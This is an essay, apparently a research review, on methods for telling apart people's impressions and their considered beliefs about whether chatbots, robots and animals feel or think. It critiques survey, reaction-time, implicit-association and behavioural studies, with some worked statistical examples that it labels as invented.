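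In a 2024 survey, Colombatto and colleagues found two dimensions in how people rated ChatGPT's mental capacities. "Experience" included happiness, enjoyment and hope, while "intelligence" included memory, deciding and knowing. These dimensions accounted for 45% and 19% of the variation, respectively. People gave the intelligence items an average of 59 out of 100, compared with 12 for the experience items. The researchers had picked ten capacities to represent each dimension, so the result confirms that people's answers follow this division but doesn't rule out others. The ten experience items were all emotions or related feelings, such as guilt, hope and relief, and none was about seeing or hearing. Someone who thought that ChatGPT perceives its input but feels nothing about it could give it the lowest possible experience score.

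### Feeling and thinking, impression and belief

A person can have an impression of a chatbot's feelings and a belief about them, and can likewise have an impression of its thinking and a belief about that. Four different statements are possible:

| | Feeling | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Impression | "It seemed sad" | "It seemed to follow my argument" |
| Belief | "I believe it can be sad" | "I believe it can reason" |

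Questionnaires about mental capacities usually ask about each capacity once, using the same wording, such as "To what extent do you think ChatGPT is capable of planning?" Factor analysis of the answers can separate the columns of this table but not the rows.

To see why, suppose ten questions ask about ten feelings, and everyone answers by weighting impression and belief equally. Both groups in the earlier invented example, the devoted companion-app users and the people who had barely used a chatbot, would answer 5 every time. Other people would give higher or lower numbers, but each person would still give the same answer to all ten questions, because each answer combines the same impression and belief in the same way. The ten questions would correlate perfectly, and factor analysis would find one dimension of feeling. Fifty more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

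Researchers could ask about each capacity twice, once as an impression and once as a belief. If the gap between the two answers varied enough from person to person, factor analysis could separate them into two dimensions. But a dimension might partly reflect how people tend to answer any question that begins "It seemed", so researchers would need to vary the wording of both the impression questions and the belief questions.

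Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, criticised the questionnaire by Gray and colleagues on similar grounds. Someone who meets a humanlike android may have a strong impression that it is hungry while knowing that machines don't get hungry, and a question about its capacity for hunger doesn't separate the impression from the knowledge. Takahashi and colleagues asked 500 Japanese people to rate seven targets on the original 18 capacities and on 21 pairs of adjectives, such as cold–warm and mechanical–humanlike. They hoped the adjectives would capture people's impressions unaffected by what they know about machines.

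The adjectives also produced an "emotion" dimension, which correlated at .80 with experience. Takahashi and colleagues concluded that the adjectives can measure much the same thing without questions about biological capacities. But that makes it harder to argue that one questionnaire measures impressions and the other measures knowledge. The targets ranged from a tree to an adult friend, and a friend will score higher than a tree on almost any measure of mind. This could produce a high correlation even if the two questionnaires gave different results for robots.

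### A correlation of .89

The effect of combining very different ratings is easier to measure in Experiment 2 of *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026). In it, 256 Americans read about a fictional assistant called Corion, which could sense and feel in one version and do neither in the other. They then filled in a sentience scale, with items such as feeling pain and perceiving with the senses, and a general mind scale, with items such as having feelings and thinking analytically. The two scales correlated at .89.

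Random error in people's answers makes correlations look weaker than they are. Researchers can estimate this error from how well the items within a scale agree with one another. The usual measure of agreement, called Cronbach's alpha, was .99 for the sentience scale and .91 for the mind scale, where 1 would mean no random error at all. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two:

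.89 / √(.99 × .91) ≈ .94

With a correlation of .94, people would rank in nearly the same order on both scales. One scale therefore seems redundant, and seeing a mind in Corion seems to mean seeing sentience in it.

But the figure combines people who read opposite descriptions. Reading that Corion could feel raised the average sentience rating from 6 to 69 and the mind rating by about 45 points. That alone would produce a high correlation, even if the two ratings were unrelated among people who read the same description. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly in a group of toddlers and adults, even if adults with large feet know no more words than other adults.

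Pauketat and colleagues report the size of each group and the differences between them, so one can estimate the correlation among people who read the same description. That correlation is about .74, or roughly .84 after correction for random error. Experiment 1 varied Corion's independence instead of its sentience. Its overall correlation was .84, and the same calculation gives about .77 within the groups. These correlations are still strong, so combining the groups doesn't fully explain the overlap. Part of it must come from the questions themselves, since both scales ask about feelings.

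This overlap affects how to interpret results about "mind". If a new voice raised a chatbot's score on the general scale, the rise might come entirely from the items about feelings, or people might just think the chatbot had become cleverer. Pauketat and colleagues' own factor analyses separated sentience from autonomy, so researchers should report those scores separately. Even then, a higher sentience score could reflect either an impression that the chatbot is sentient or a belief that it is.

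### Hunger in a dog and in a chatbot

Researchers often want to compare a chatbot's score with an animal's. For the comparison to be fair, the questions must measure the same thing for both. This is measurement invariance again, applied to the beings that people rate instead of to groups of respondents. As an equation for each question:

rating = starting level + loading × belief that the being can feel + error

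The starting level is the rating a being would get from someone who thought it felt nothing. Invariance requires the dog and the chatbot to have the same starting level and the same loading.

Hunger is a poor item for measuring perceived experience, because people's ratings of it also depend on whether something needs food. A man might believe that his dog and a chatbot have an equal capacity for feeling, and rate both 6 out of 10 for fear and for joy. For hunger he gives the dog 9, because it needs food, and the chatbot 0, because it has no stomach. The dog's average is then 7 and the chatbot's is 4, so a researcher would report a three-point gap in perceived experience, although the man believes their capacities are equal.

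Hunger had the highest loading on experience in the survey by Gray and colleagues. Pauketat and colleagues point out that it combines having a body, needing food, feeling a sensation and feeling an emotion, which go together in animals but might not in AI. Malle left hunger out of one of his robot studies because it plainly doesn't apply to robots. Dropping it would correct the imaginary man's averages, making both 6.

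Other items may fail in less obvious ways. People might take "memory" to mean recalling a childhood holiday when they rate a woman, and storing files when they rate a computer. In Weisman and colleagues' results, one item's connections did change with the beings rated. When people rated beetles and robots, "doing computations" had a loading of between −.73 and −.79 on body, meaning that respondents who credited a being with computation tended to deny it hunger and pain. With all 21 entities in the study, the loading on body shrank to −.40 and the item went mainly with heart, alongside guilt and embarrassment. This doesn't necessarily mean that people thought differently about computation, because the larger set included adult humans, who can do sums and feel guilty.

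Comparisons between countries can go wrong in the same way. In a survey by Takahashi and colleagues, Japanese respondents gave robots and supercomputers higher agency scores than adult humans, unlike the mostly American respondents in the original survey. The researchers suggest a cultural difference. But the original respondents saw a photograph of Kismet, a robot that babbles and makes faces, while the Japanese respondents saw only words such as "super computer". The two groups may also have understood "planning" and "memory" differently.

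Researchers can test for invariance by estimating the equation separately for each being and checking whether the starting levels and loadings match. This test would detect the problem with hunger, because ratings of hunger behave differently from ratings of fear and joy. It couldn't detect a bias that affected every question equally. If people lowered all their ratings of a chatbot by two points because they thought attributing feelings to software sounds foolish, the ratings would still be consistent with one another, and researchers would interpret the two points as a difference in belief.

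### A robot that someone stabs

Ratings of a robot's capacities shouldn't depend on how its caretaker behaves if they reflect only considered beliefs about the machine. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in two experiments, with 429 and 677 people, reported in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. Respondents read about a robot named George, who could detect and show emotions in some versions and had no emotional abilities in others. His caretaker, Dr Richardson, either regularly oiled his circuits or regularly stabbed a scalpel into his sensors. Respondents then rated their agreement that George could feel pain, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

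| Average agreement that George can feel pain | Harmed | Not harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| Experiment 1, no emotional abilities | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Experiment 2, shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Experiment 2, no emotional abilities | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Harm raised the average in every row, although the two robots in each row were described as having the same abilities. The effect was small, much smaller than that of describing George as emotional. Every average stayed below the midpoint of 4, so respondents generally disagreed that George could feel pain, but those who read about the scalpel disagreed less strongly.

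Wieringa and colleagues explain the result with the theory that people see every moral wrong as having a culprit and a victim, so seeing a culprit leads them to see a suffering victim. If so, an impression affected respondents' answers about George's capacities. But some respondents may have taken the abuse as a hint that George could suffer, since writers don't usually dwell on cruelty to things that can't be hurt. The hint was stronger in Experiment 2, where the text made clear that Richardson knew his actions were harmful to the robot. That experiment can't separate the effect of harm from the effect of implying that George could be harmed.

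Reading about harm didn't detectably change the ratings of George's mind as a whole, which used the capacities from the survey by Gray and colleagues. Wieringa and colleagues divided this result into two effects. Reading about harm raised the pain ratings, and people who gave higher pain ratings also gave higher mind ratings, so the indirect effect was positive. Among people with equal pain ratings, those who had read about harm gave slightly lower mind ratings. Wieringa and colleagues interpreted this negative effect as a sign of dehumanization, perhaps because respondents were trying to justify the abuse.

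A simpler explanation is that harm raised the answer about pain and did nothing else. Someone who would otherwise have answered 2 would then answer 3, but still give George the low mind ratings typical of people who answer 2. Those ratings would look too low when the analysis compared this person with people who answered 3 without reading about any harm. The same negative effect would appear even if nobody had dehumanized George.

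### Predicting advice-taking, punishment and loneliness

Even if the dimensions mix impression and belief, they could still measure something important. The best evidence that they do is that experience scores predict different things from agency or intelligence scores.

Colombatto and colleagues gave respondents a quiz on countries' populations and let them change each answer after seeing advice presented as ChatGPT's. When the advice contradicted their first answer, respondents switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT's intelligence more highly took the advice more often. Among people who credited it with almost no feelings, an intelligence rating 10 points higher was associated with switching about 3 percentage points more often. Respondents who gave higher experience ratings took the advice slightly less often.

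If the two scores only reflected a tendency to choose high numbers, they should have predicted advice-taking in the same direction. A single "mind" score would have hidden this difference, because the two relationships would have partly cancelled out. This may have happened with the separate question about consciousness, which was related to both dimensions. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice.

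Gray and colleagues found a similar division in moral judgements. Respondents thought characters with more agency would deserve more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of .82, compared with .22 for experience), and that it would be more painful to harm characters with more experience (.85, compared with .26 for agency). Jacobs (2025), in *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, found that loneliness predicted higher experience ratings of language models but not higher agency ratings, although the link depended on people's previous use of these models.

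These results are good evidence that people distinguish feeling from thinking in machines, and that this distinction affects how they treat machines. But the results don't show whether the experience score reflects an impression or a belief. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may trust an emotional AI's facts less because they expect it to be volatile or biased. Someone could react this way because they believe ChatGPT has emotions, or because they think it has none but find its manner too emotional for a geography quiz. Loneliness could also make people more easily moved by a chatbot's kind words or more willing to believe that the chatbot means what it says, and either would raise the experience score.

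## Comparing immediate reactions with considered answers

Taking two different measurements from the same person might separate impression from belief, which adding more capacities to a questionnaire doesn't do. The simplest way is to ask two questions, one about the encounter and one about considered belief. Researchers have also compared what people say about a machine with how quickly they say it and with how they treat the machine.

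### "It seemed to feel" and "it does feel"

Suppose 100 people talk with a chatbot for ten minutes and then answer two yes-or-no questions: "Did it seem to have feelings while you were talking?" and "Do you believe that it has feelings?" These results are invented:

| | Believe it has feelings | Don't believe it has feelings |
|---|---|---|
| It seemed to have feelings | 15 | 40 |
| It didn't seem to have feelings | 5 | 40 |

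The 15 people at the top left had the impression that the chatbot has feelings and believe that it does. The 40 beside them had the same impression but don't believe it, like the companion-app users who cried over something they knew was an algorithm. The 5 at the bottom left had no such impression of this chatbot but believe it has feelings, perhaps because they think any sufficiently complex computer does. The other 40 had no impression of feelings and don't believe the chatbot has any.

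If a researcher merged the two questions into one score, 37.5% of all the answers would be "yes", which matches neither the share of people who had the impression (55%) nor the share who held the belief (20%). The Global Dialogues item on whether an AI had ever seemed conscious measures only the impression.

Even the two separate totals don't show whether impression and belief are linked. In the first group, 27% of the people to whom the chatbot seemed to have feelings believe that it does, compared with 11% of the others. Another 100 people could produce the same totals with 11 and 44 in the top row and 9 and 36 in the bottom row. In that group, one person in five believes that the chatbot has feelings, whether or not it seemed to have them, so impression and belief are unrelated. The link in the first group could run in either direction, since someone who already believes that chatbots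 have feelings may be quicker to notice signs of them.

Researchers can measure how much a question about impressions influences the answer to a later question about belief by asking a random half of the sample about belief first. If 20% say yes to the belief question when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, asking about impressions first has added ten percentage points. Asking about belief a week before the conversation would avoid this effect, but it would miss any belief that the conversation produced.

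If people answer on scales from 0 to 10, a researcher can subtract each person's belief from their impression. Unfortunately, this gap is usually less reliable than either answer. Reliability here means the share of the variation between people that isn't random error. If both answers vary by the same amount, each has a reliability of .80 and they correlate at .70, the reliability of the gap is:

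(.80 − .70) / (1 − .70) ≈ .33

Noise would then account for two thirds of the variation in people's gaps. The average gap in a large sample could still be accurate, but the researcher could say little about which people had large gaps.

Paired questions would be a good test of Macrine's hypothesis that people respond to a chatbot's signals regardless of what they believe about it. Researchers could first record people's beliefs, then randomly assign them to a chatbot that gives fluent, attentive replies or one that gives slow, irrelevant ones. If she is right, the better replies should raise answers to the "seemed" question about as much among firm disbelievers as among everyone else.

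Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed six studies in which a total of 967 people watched or met a humanoid robot called Ray, rated its capacities from 1 to 7, and said whether it had "a mind". The average rating for feelings was below the midpoint of 4 in every study, yet in five of them between 38% and 56% of people said Ray had a mind. For the remaining study, the paper's table gives 70%, but its regression implies about 30%, so the "yes" and "no" counts are probably swapped. Each extra point on the feelings scale multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 1.76, enough to raise a 50% chance to 64%.

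Koban and Banks regard the capacity ratings as closer to perception and the yes-or-no answer as a more deliberate decision. That is debatable, because people gave both answers after the encounter and neither question mentioned how Ray had seemed. Someone who said Ray had a mind but rated its feelings low may have meant only that it could think. Koban and Banks acknowledge they can't tell whether people first saw feelings and then inferred a mind, or decided that Ray had a mind and adjusted their ratings of its feelings to match.

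### One robot and robots in general

In a 2008 experiment, people saw a photo of a robot or human interviewer and read the transcript of a health interview. The interviewer was polite in half of the transcripts and impolite in the rest. Participants summarised the conversation in their own words and marked adjectives describing the interviewer as true or false. Later, they filled in a survey on whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings. They described the robot in the transcript in markedly human terms, but in the survey they attributed very few such states to robots in general.

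People seem to have formed an impression of one robot that contradicted their belief about robots in general. But the two tasks also differed in wording. Calling an interviewer rude describes its behaviour, and a person can call a letter rude without thinking that the letter has feelings. A cleaner test would have asked whether this particular robot seemed to have feelings and whether it had them. People who had read about the robot did attribute somewhat more mind to robots in general than people who had read about the human, which suggests that an encounter can affect general views, at least for the rest of the session.

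Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 postings in online forums about AIBO, Sony's robot dog, rather than asking questions. In 75% of cases the forum members treated AIBO as technology, and in 60% they attributed mental states to it. They seldom suggested that it had moral standing, for example that it had rights or deserved respect. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, put the figure for moral standing at 12% and quote an owner who knew that his AIBO was a machine but wrote that "he's more of a person to me".

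The members were writing to one another, so they had no researcher to please. But they were writing as fans, and "he wants his ball" is the shortest way to describe a robot dog heading for a ball. Even Peter Kahn, one of the researchers, called AIBO "he" while denying that it cared about anyone: "he doesn't really care about you, even if it seems like he does" (University of Washington, *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons*, 2002).

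One way to allow for such shorthand is to count how often people use it for other gadgets. *Anthropomorphic Language in Online Forums about Roomba, AIBO and the iPad* compares 750 postings about AIBO (a robot dog), Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) and the iPad. In early counts from the project, about 56% of the language in the AIBO forum was classed as anthropomorphic, compared with 11% in the Roomba forum and 2% in the iPad forum. So the AIBO owners weren't just talking as people do about any device. The comparison can't show whether they believed what they wrote, since it's also more natural to describe a robot as doglike when it resembles a dog.

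The 12% is hard to interpret too. Few people discuss rights on a hobby forum, so most members may never have considered whether AIBO had any. When Kahn, Friedman and other colleagues later asked children moral questions directly, 76% of the children granted AIBO moral standing, compared with 86% for a living dog. Two of the five questions were whether it would be all right to throw AIBO in the garbage or destroy it. Kahn and colleagues point out that a child might object to destroying an expensive computer because it would be wasteful.

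### Robovie and the closet

Kahn and colleagues observed 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 as each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that showed them an aquarium, chatted and played a guessing game. A second experimenter interrupted the game and ordered Robovie into a closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair, that her words hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark. The researchers then interviewed each child for 50 minutes.

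Nearly all the children (94%) hugged Robovie when it asked for a hug, but only 60% said that it had feelings, so at least 34% hugged it without clearly saying that it could feel. Similarly, in the interview, 81% said they would feel a need to comfort Robovie if it said "I'm sad", but 64% said that it could be sad. At least 17% would therefore feel a need to comfort it without clearly saying that it could be sad.

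These minimums are useful because they compare the same children. But a hug is weak evidence of an impression, because Robovie had asked for it politely, and a child might also hug someone in a bear costume who asked politely. When Robovie complimented the children on their "orange" shoes, which weren't orange, 58% didn't correct it. Asked why, 37% said that they were being polite or that the situation was awkward. One said, "I just sort of met him, don't want to like embarrass him."

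Politeness may also have affected the interview. The interviewer was the first experimenter, who had treated Robovie as a companion throughout and had conceded an argument to it about coral. A child could easily have guessed that she took its feelings seriously. The interview also started immediately after Robovie said it was scared, so the children's answers were more considered than a hug but still influenced by the impression that it had a mind.

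A hidden person was controlling Robovie, which is another complication. When the interviewer said that another child had suspected this, 81% of the children explicitly disagreed. Some of the remaining 19% may have been thinking of the operator's feelings when they talked about Robovie's.

On the moral questions, children judged Robovie differently from both a person and an object. Fifty-four percent said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. But someone can call a robot's treatment unfair without believing that the robot has experiences. In *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, Gary found that adults thought Robovie could be in an unfair situation but couldn't experience unfairness. By "unfair", they might have meant only that Robovie had missed its turn.

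### Timed answers

Response times can be informative when everyone gives the same answer. Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011), in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, proposed that simple features such as eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour automatically incline people to see something as conscious. Adults may overrule this inclination, but doing so should take time. To test this, they asked people to decide as quickly as possible whether insects, plants, vehicles and other things had properties such as feeling pain or happiness.

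As predicted, people took longer to deny conscious states to insects than to vehicles. But *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) reports that people were also slow to deny them to plants, which have no eyes and don't interact with anyone. The slow responses to plants suggest a simpler explanation, that people take longer over difficult questions. Insects and plants are alive, so they are more like the things that feel pain than a car is, and someone might hesitate over them without being inclined to say "yes".

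A similar test for chatbots would also have to allow for how quickly people recognise each name. Here are some invented average times, in milliseconds, for people who correctly reject the statement about wood and deny the one about sadness:

| | "Is made of wood" | "Can feel sad" |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet program | 680 | 700 |
| Chatbot | 720 | 850 |

People take 150 milliseconds longer to deny that the chatbot can feel sad than to deny that the spreadsheet can. They also take 40 milliseconds longer to reject the statement about wood for the chatbot than for the spreadsheet, a delay that has nothing to do with sadness. Subtracting this delay leaves 110 milliseconds, which could come from overruling an impression or from uncertainty about the answer.

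A deadline might help separate the impression of a mind from belief in experience. If people have to suppress the impression, giving them less time should lead more of them to say that the chatbot can feel sad. But a deadline could also increase "yes" answers by making people guess. Suppose 5% say yes when they have plenty of time. If a deadline turned one answer in ten into a coin flip, the share would rise to 9.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%). Researchers would therefore need to check that "yes" answers rose more for the statement about chatbot sadness than for an equally difficult false statement about something else.

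Koban and Banks recommend a two-response procedure, in which each person answers quickly and then answers again after time to think. In a typical version, people must give the first answer within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which leaves them less capacity for reasoning. Researchers can then see who changes their mind and in which direction.

The speed of an answer does not reliably show whether it reflects an impression or a belief. A programmer may deny that chatbots feel anything as automatically as she says two plus two is four. Her fast answer would be a belief, and if she then recalled a touching conversation, her slower answer might reflect the impression. Dawkins came to think that Claude was conscious after long conversations and defended that view with an argument. Koban and Banks note that reflection often just rationalises first impressions.

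Even the evidence that people use slower reasoning to restrain themselves from attributing mental states to robots is mixed. In *You, Robot*, Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2014) described a simple robot and a human to respondents. Fewer people agreed that the robot "saw green" than that it "detected green" or "identified the green box". The researchers thought that respondents were applying the common belief that robots have no minds. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma (2013) identified possible confounds in the experiment. After he controlled for them, about half of respondents agreed that the robot saw the object. Some of them may have meant only that it had a working camera, as with the item on seeing in the survey by Weisman and colleagues.

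### Implicit measures

Researchers use implicit measures to infer a person's attitude from a task that doesn't ask about it. The best-known is the implicit association test. In a version for chatbots, people would sort names and words as fast as possible with two keys. First, they might press the left key for "ChatGPT" or a feeling word such as "joy", and the right key for "Excel" or a mechanical word such as "gear". Then "ChatGPT" and "Excel" would swap keys. Someone who averaged 700 milliseconds with the first arrangement and 760 with the second would apparently associate feelings more with ChatGPT than with Excel.

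Quickly associating ChatGPT with feelings doesn't show that a person believes it has them. People associate Bambi with sadness, and a sceptic who has read fifty articles denying that chatbots feel might associate chatbots with feelings because the words keep appearing together. The test also only compares ChatGPT with Excel, so a fast score could mean that Excel seems especially mechanical. The score is a difference between two response speeds, so it can be unreliable for the same reason as a difference between two ratings.

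In *Model of dual anthropomorphism* (2018), Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues tried to separate an automatic tendency to see a robot as humanlike (implicit anthropomorphism) from a considered judgement that it is (explicit anthropomorphism). Forty students in Japan hosted a quiz with a version of the robot Robovie as the contestant. For half of them, the robot reacted to its results with gestures and sounds such as "Yippee". To encourage reflection, the researchers also told half of the students that they would have to explain their questionnaire answers. They told the others that their answers would be anonymous.

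For the implicit measure, a picture of a robot appeared for a tenth of a second, followed by the silhouette of a person or an object. Students had half a second to classify the silhouette. If they automatically saw the robot as humanlike, its picture should have helped them recognise a person. The questionnaires provided the explicit measure. The robot also asked the students to rate its performance out of 100, because people tend to rate a computer more generously when the computer itself asks, as if to be polite.

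The emotional robot scored higher on humanlike traits (3.7 out of 7, compared with 3.1) and on performance (73 compared with 64), but it made no detectable difference to the silhouette task. The researchers had expected it to affect both measures of anthropomorphism. They had expected the instruction to explain to affect only the questionnaires, but it made no detectable difference to any measure. Contrary to their expectations, the silhouette task did not predict who rated the robot's performance generously.

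The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that social treatment of machines is related to implicit but not explicit anthropomorphism. The researchers based this claim on a pattern they found afterwards. Among the 20 students who expected anonymity, those who gave the robot more humanlike traits also rated its performance more highly. The 20 who expected to explain themselves showed no such relationship. The researchers suggested that the first group had reported their implicit attitudes on the questionnaire and the second group their explicit ones.

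That is possible, but they reported no test of whether the two relationships differed. A rough calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about .1, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. With so many possible patterns to look for, this is weak evidence.

Złotowski and colleagues dropped a scale of how much people trust their intuition because its reliability was too low (Cronbach's alpha of .38). Students' accuracy on the silhouette task was highly consistent (alphas of .97 and .98), but its correlations with the other measures were weak and negative, and the researchers doubted that the task measured anthropomorphism. Its high consistency could reflect how good students were at recognising silhouettes.

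### Switching off or harming a robot

Reluctance to hurt a machine is an imperfect measure of belief that it can suffer, though it seems harder to dismiss than a word or a reaction time. If researchers ask someone to switch off a robot and record whether she refuses or how long she hesitates, she may hesitate because she is surprised, afraid of breaking something expensive or unsure whether the experimenter means it. She may also comply because the experimenter told her to, even if she thinks the robot is suffering.

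Stated objections to harming a robot are also weak evidence that people believe it has feelings. In the Robovie interviews, 79% of the children said it would be wrong for aliens to crush the robot in a machine like a car crusher. At least 19% of the children objected without clearly saying it had feelings. They may have thought it would be a waste to crush such an impressive machine.

A better experiment would compare several kinds of protest. Suppose people take an average of 4 seconds to switch off a silent robot, 8 seconds if it says "Please wait, I haven't saved your file" and 9 seconds if it says "Please don't, I'm scared". The frightened plea adds 5 seconds compared with silence, but the plea about the file adds 4 without mentioning fear, so only the remaining second could be a response to fear. Researchers would still have to ask people whether they believed the robot was afraid, because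 someone might hesitate at an upsetting voice while being certain that the robot felt nothing.

### Illusion or character

Several of these results are consistent with people treating a machine as if it had feelings while denying that it does. One explanation, which Seth suggests, is that the impression resembles a persistent illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, even after you measure them. Arico and colleagues likewise wrote of "powerful, if overridable, inclinations" to see minds. On this view, a user who says a chatbot seemed sad is describing how it appeared to her, while knowing or suspecting that it wasn't sad.

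Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argued instead that people see a robot's machinery, interpret it as depicting a character and then pretend to interact with that character. A child who comforts Robovie would be like a theatregoer who pities King Lear without worrying about the actor. People also keep track of the makers and owners responsible for the robot.

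If Clark and Fischer are right, even "Does it have feelings?" is ambiguous. An actor playing King Lear may be happy while Lear is unhappy, so someone asked whether he is unhappy could correctly answer yes or no. Similarly, some people at the top left of the paired table might be describing a character without believing that any machine feels. A researcher could ask separately, "Is the character you talked to sad?" and "Does the computer system running it feel sad?"

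Another test is to ask people whether they are pretending. Kahn and colleagues describe a study by Rachel Severson in which children aged 7 and 10 talked about the robot dinosaur Pleo and several comparison objects. When a child said that Pleo could feel, Severson asked whether they had to pretend that it could. The answers revealed pretence about a stuffed dog but not about Pleo. Kahn and colleagues also note that the children in their own study largely kept their views of Robovie through a long interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them.

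These are good reasons to doubt that the children were playing a conscious game of make-believe. They count less against a broader version of the theory, in which people start treating a robot as a character without noticing. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people may be unable to accurately report how they interpret a robot, in which case asking them whether they are pretending could miss much of it.

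Critics have argued that automatic processes matter more than Clark and Fischer allow and that people put robots in a category of their own. The Robovie interviews give the second point some support. When asked whether Robovie was alive, 38% of the children wouldn't say yes or no, and one called it "half living, half not". A yes-or-no question about the character or the machine might force such a child to choose between two descriptions they reject.

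The illusion and depiction accounts make different predictions. If the impression is an illusion, it should persist when researchers ask people to regard the chatbot as just a machine. If it depends on going along with a character, many people should be able to drop it, as they can step back from a film. But films also frighten people who know that the monster is an actor, so a persistent impression wouldn't rule out depiction. The better test is whether people can drop the impression on request. Researchers could ask the "seemed" questions before and after the instruction, with a comparison group that answers twice without it. Some people would presumably say that the impression had gone even if it hadn't, because the researcher had asked them to drop it.

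## Same behaviour, different species or machine: designs from animal research

If a woman says that a chatbot seemed hurt, she may be responding to what it wrote or to what she already thought about chatbots. Asking her separately about her impression and her belief doesn't show how much the chatbot's words and her earlier views each contributed. Researchers who study how people see animals can separate these influences by attributing the same behaviour to different species and checking whether people's ratings depend on the behaviour or the species.

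### A dog, a fish and an electric shock

Suppose 400 people each read one of four short descriptions. A dog or a fish has received a mild electric shock at the end of its enclosure where its food is. In one version, it carries on feeding there. In the other, it stays away from that end even when it is hungry. Readers then rate how much pain the animal felt, from 0 to 10. These averages are invented:

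| | Keeps feeding there | Stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 8 |
| Fish | 2 | 4 |

The design treats each average as a sum:

rating = baseline + behaviour + kind + interaction

"Kind" means the kind of being, here a dog or a fish. The baseline is 2, the rating for a fish that keeps feeding. Staying away adds 2 points for a fish (the effect of behaviour), and being a dog adds 1 point if the animal keeps feeding (the effect of kind). If these two effects simply added up, a dog that stayed away would get 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. It gets 8, and the extra 3 points are the interaction. Staying away raises the rating by 5 points for a dog but only 2 for a fish, so readers gave the same behaviour more weight in a dog.

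(Many papers report average effects instead. Staying away adds 3.5 points on average across the two species, and being a dog adds 2.5 on average across the two behaviours. The gap between 5 and 2 is still 3 points.)

Both animals receive the shock in every version. If the text mentioned a shock only for the animals that stayed away, readers might respond to the injury instead of the behaviour.

The wording of the question can reverse the interaction. Suppose the researchers ask whether dogs or fish can feel pain at all, instead of how much pain this animal felt. Most readers are already sure that dogs can, so the dog might get 9 in both versions, while the fish goes from 4 to 6. Nobody's views have changed, but the behaviour now seems to count for more in a fish because the dog's rating had almost no room to rise.

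Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because the estimate combines the random error of all four averages. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and 100 people read each version, the standard error of the interaction is 0.5 points. The study would easily detect an interaction of 3 points but would miss one of 1 point about half the time.

This design separates the effect of behaviour from the effect of species, but it doesn't separate impression from belief. A reader may take the animal's avoidance as evidence and conclude from it that the animal felt pain. She may also rate the fish low just because she pictures a blank face. To separate impression from belief as well, researchers would have to ask about both in all four versions.

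An interaction also doesn't show that people are biased. It's reasonable to draw different conclusions from a baby's cry and a car alarm, even when they're equally loud.

### Species without a story, and stories with different species

In 1993, Eddy, Gallup and Povinelli compared how far people credited different animals with the ability to recognise themselves, recognise intentions and deceive others. People credited an animal with more of these abilities the more closely it resembled humans or was related to them. *The mind behind anthropomorphic thinking* (Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal, 2015) reviews this study alongside several similar ones.

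Such a survey varies the species but doesn't specify any behaviour, so respondents supply their own. Someone rating a chimpanzee may remember a film of one in front of a mirror, while someone rating a frog may remember nothing in particular. The difference between their ratings then reflects both the species and the behaviour they have seen.

In 1997, Mitchell and Hamm gave undergraduates stories about mammals, including humans, that behaved in ways suggestive of jealousy or deception. According to Servais (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Animal Interactions*, the stories varied the species and the context but kept the behaviour the same. The students then said how far they agreed with psychological descriptions of the animal. The context affected their answers, but the species did not.

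The two results are compatible. People who know only an animal's species have to judge by that, while people who also know what it did may rely mostly on its actions and the situation. But Mitchell and Hamm used only mammals, while surveys that name only the species often include animals much less like humans. Their students might have responded differently to a fish. "Jealous" can also be shorthand for a pattern of behaviour, such as pushing between a companion and a rival, so a student could agree that a dog was jealous without having considered whether the dog experiences anything.

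Servais argues that questionnaires about species record a culture's ideas about animals and reveal little about how people respond when they deal with one. On this view, people who are involved with an animal see its mood directly in what it does, as an experienced keeper sees anxiety in the way a chimpanzee bobs and raises its hair. This is a good reason not to use a species questionnaire to measure impressions. However, Mitchell and Hamm's students were also reading rather than dealing with an animal, so their answers don't show how people respond in an encounter either.

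People can also recognise an animal's distress without responding to it as they would to a person's. Servais cites a biology laboratory that kept rats awaiting the guillotine in a separate room, where they couldn't see or smell the killings. The staff said they did this because distress calls would cause emotional changes in the rats and spoil the data. This precaution shows that the staff took the calls as signs of distress, but not that they pitied the rats or had any view on what the rats felt.

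### Belief in Animal Mind

The Belief in Animal Mind scale, which the psychologist Adelma Hills introduced in 1995, measures people's general views without any story or encounter. Knight, Vrij and colleagues, in *Attitudes Towards Animal Use and Belief in Animal Mind*, gave it to 96 adults whom they approached in public places around Portsmouth in England. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale:

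- Most animals are unaware of what is happening to them.
- Most animals can experience a range of feelings and emotions, such as pain, fear, contentment and maternal affection.
- Most animals can think to some extent to solve problems and decide what to do.
- Most animals are more like computer programs, responding mechanically to instinct without awareness of what they are doing.

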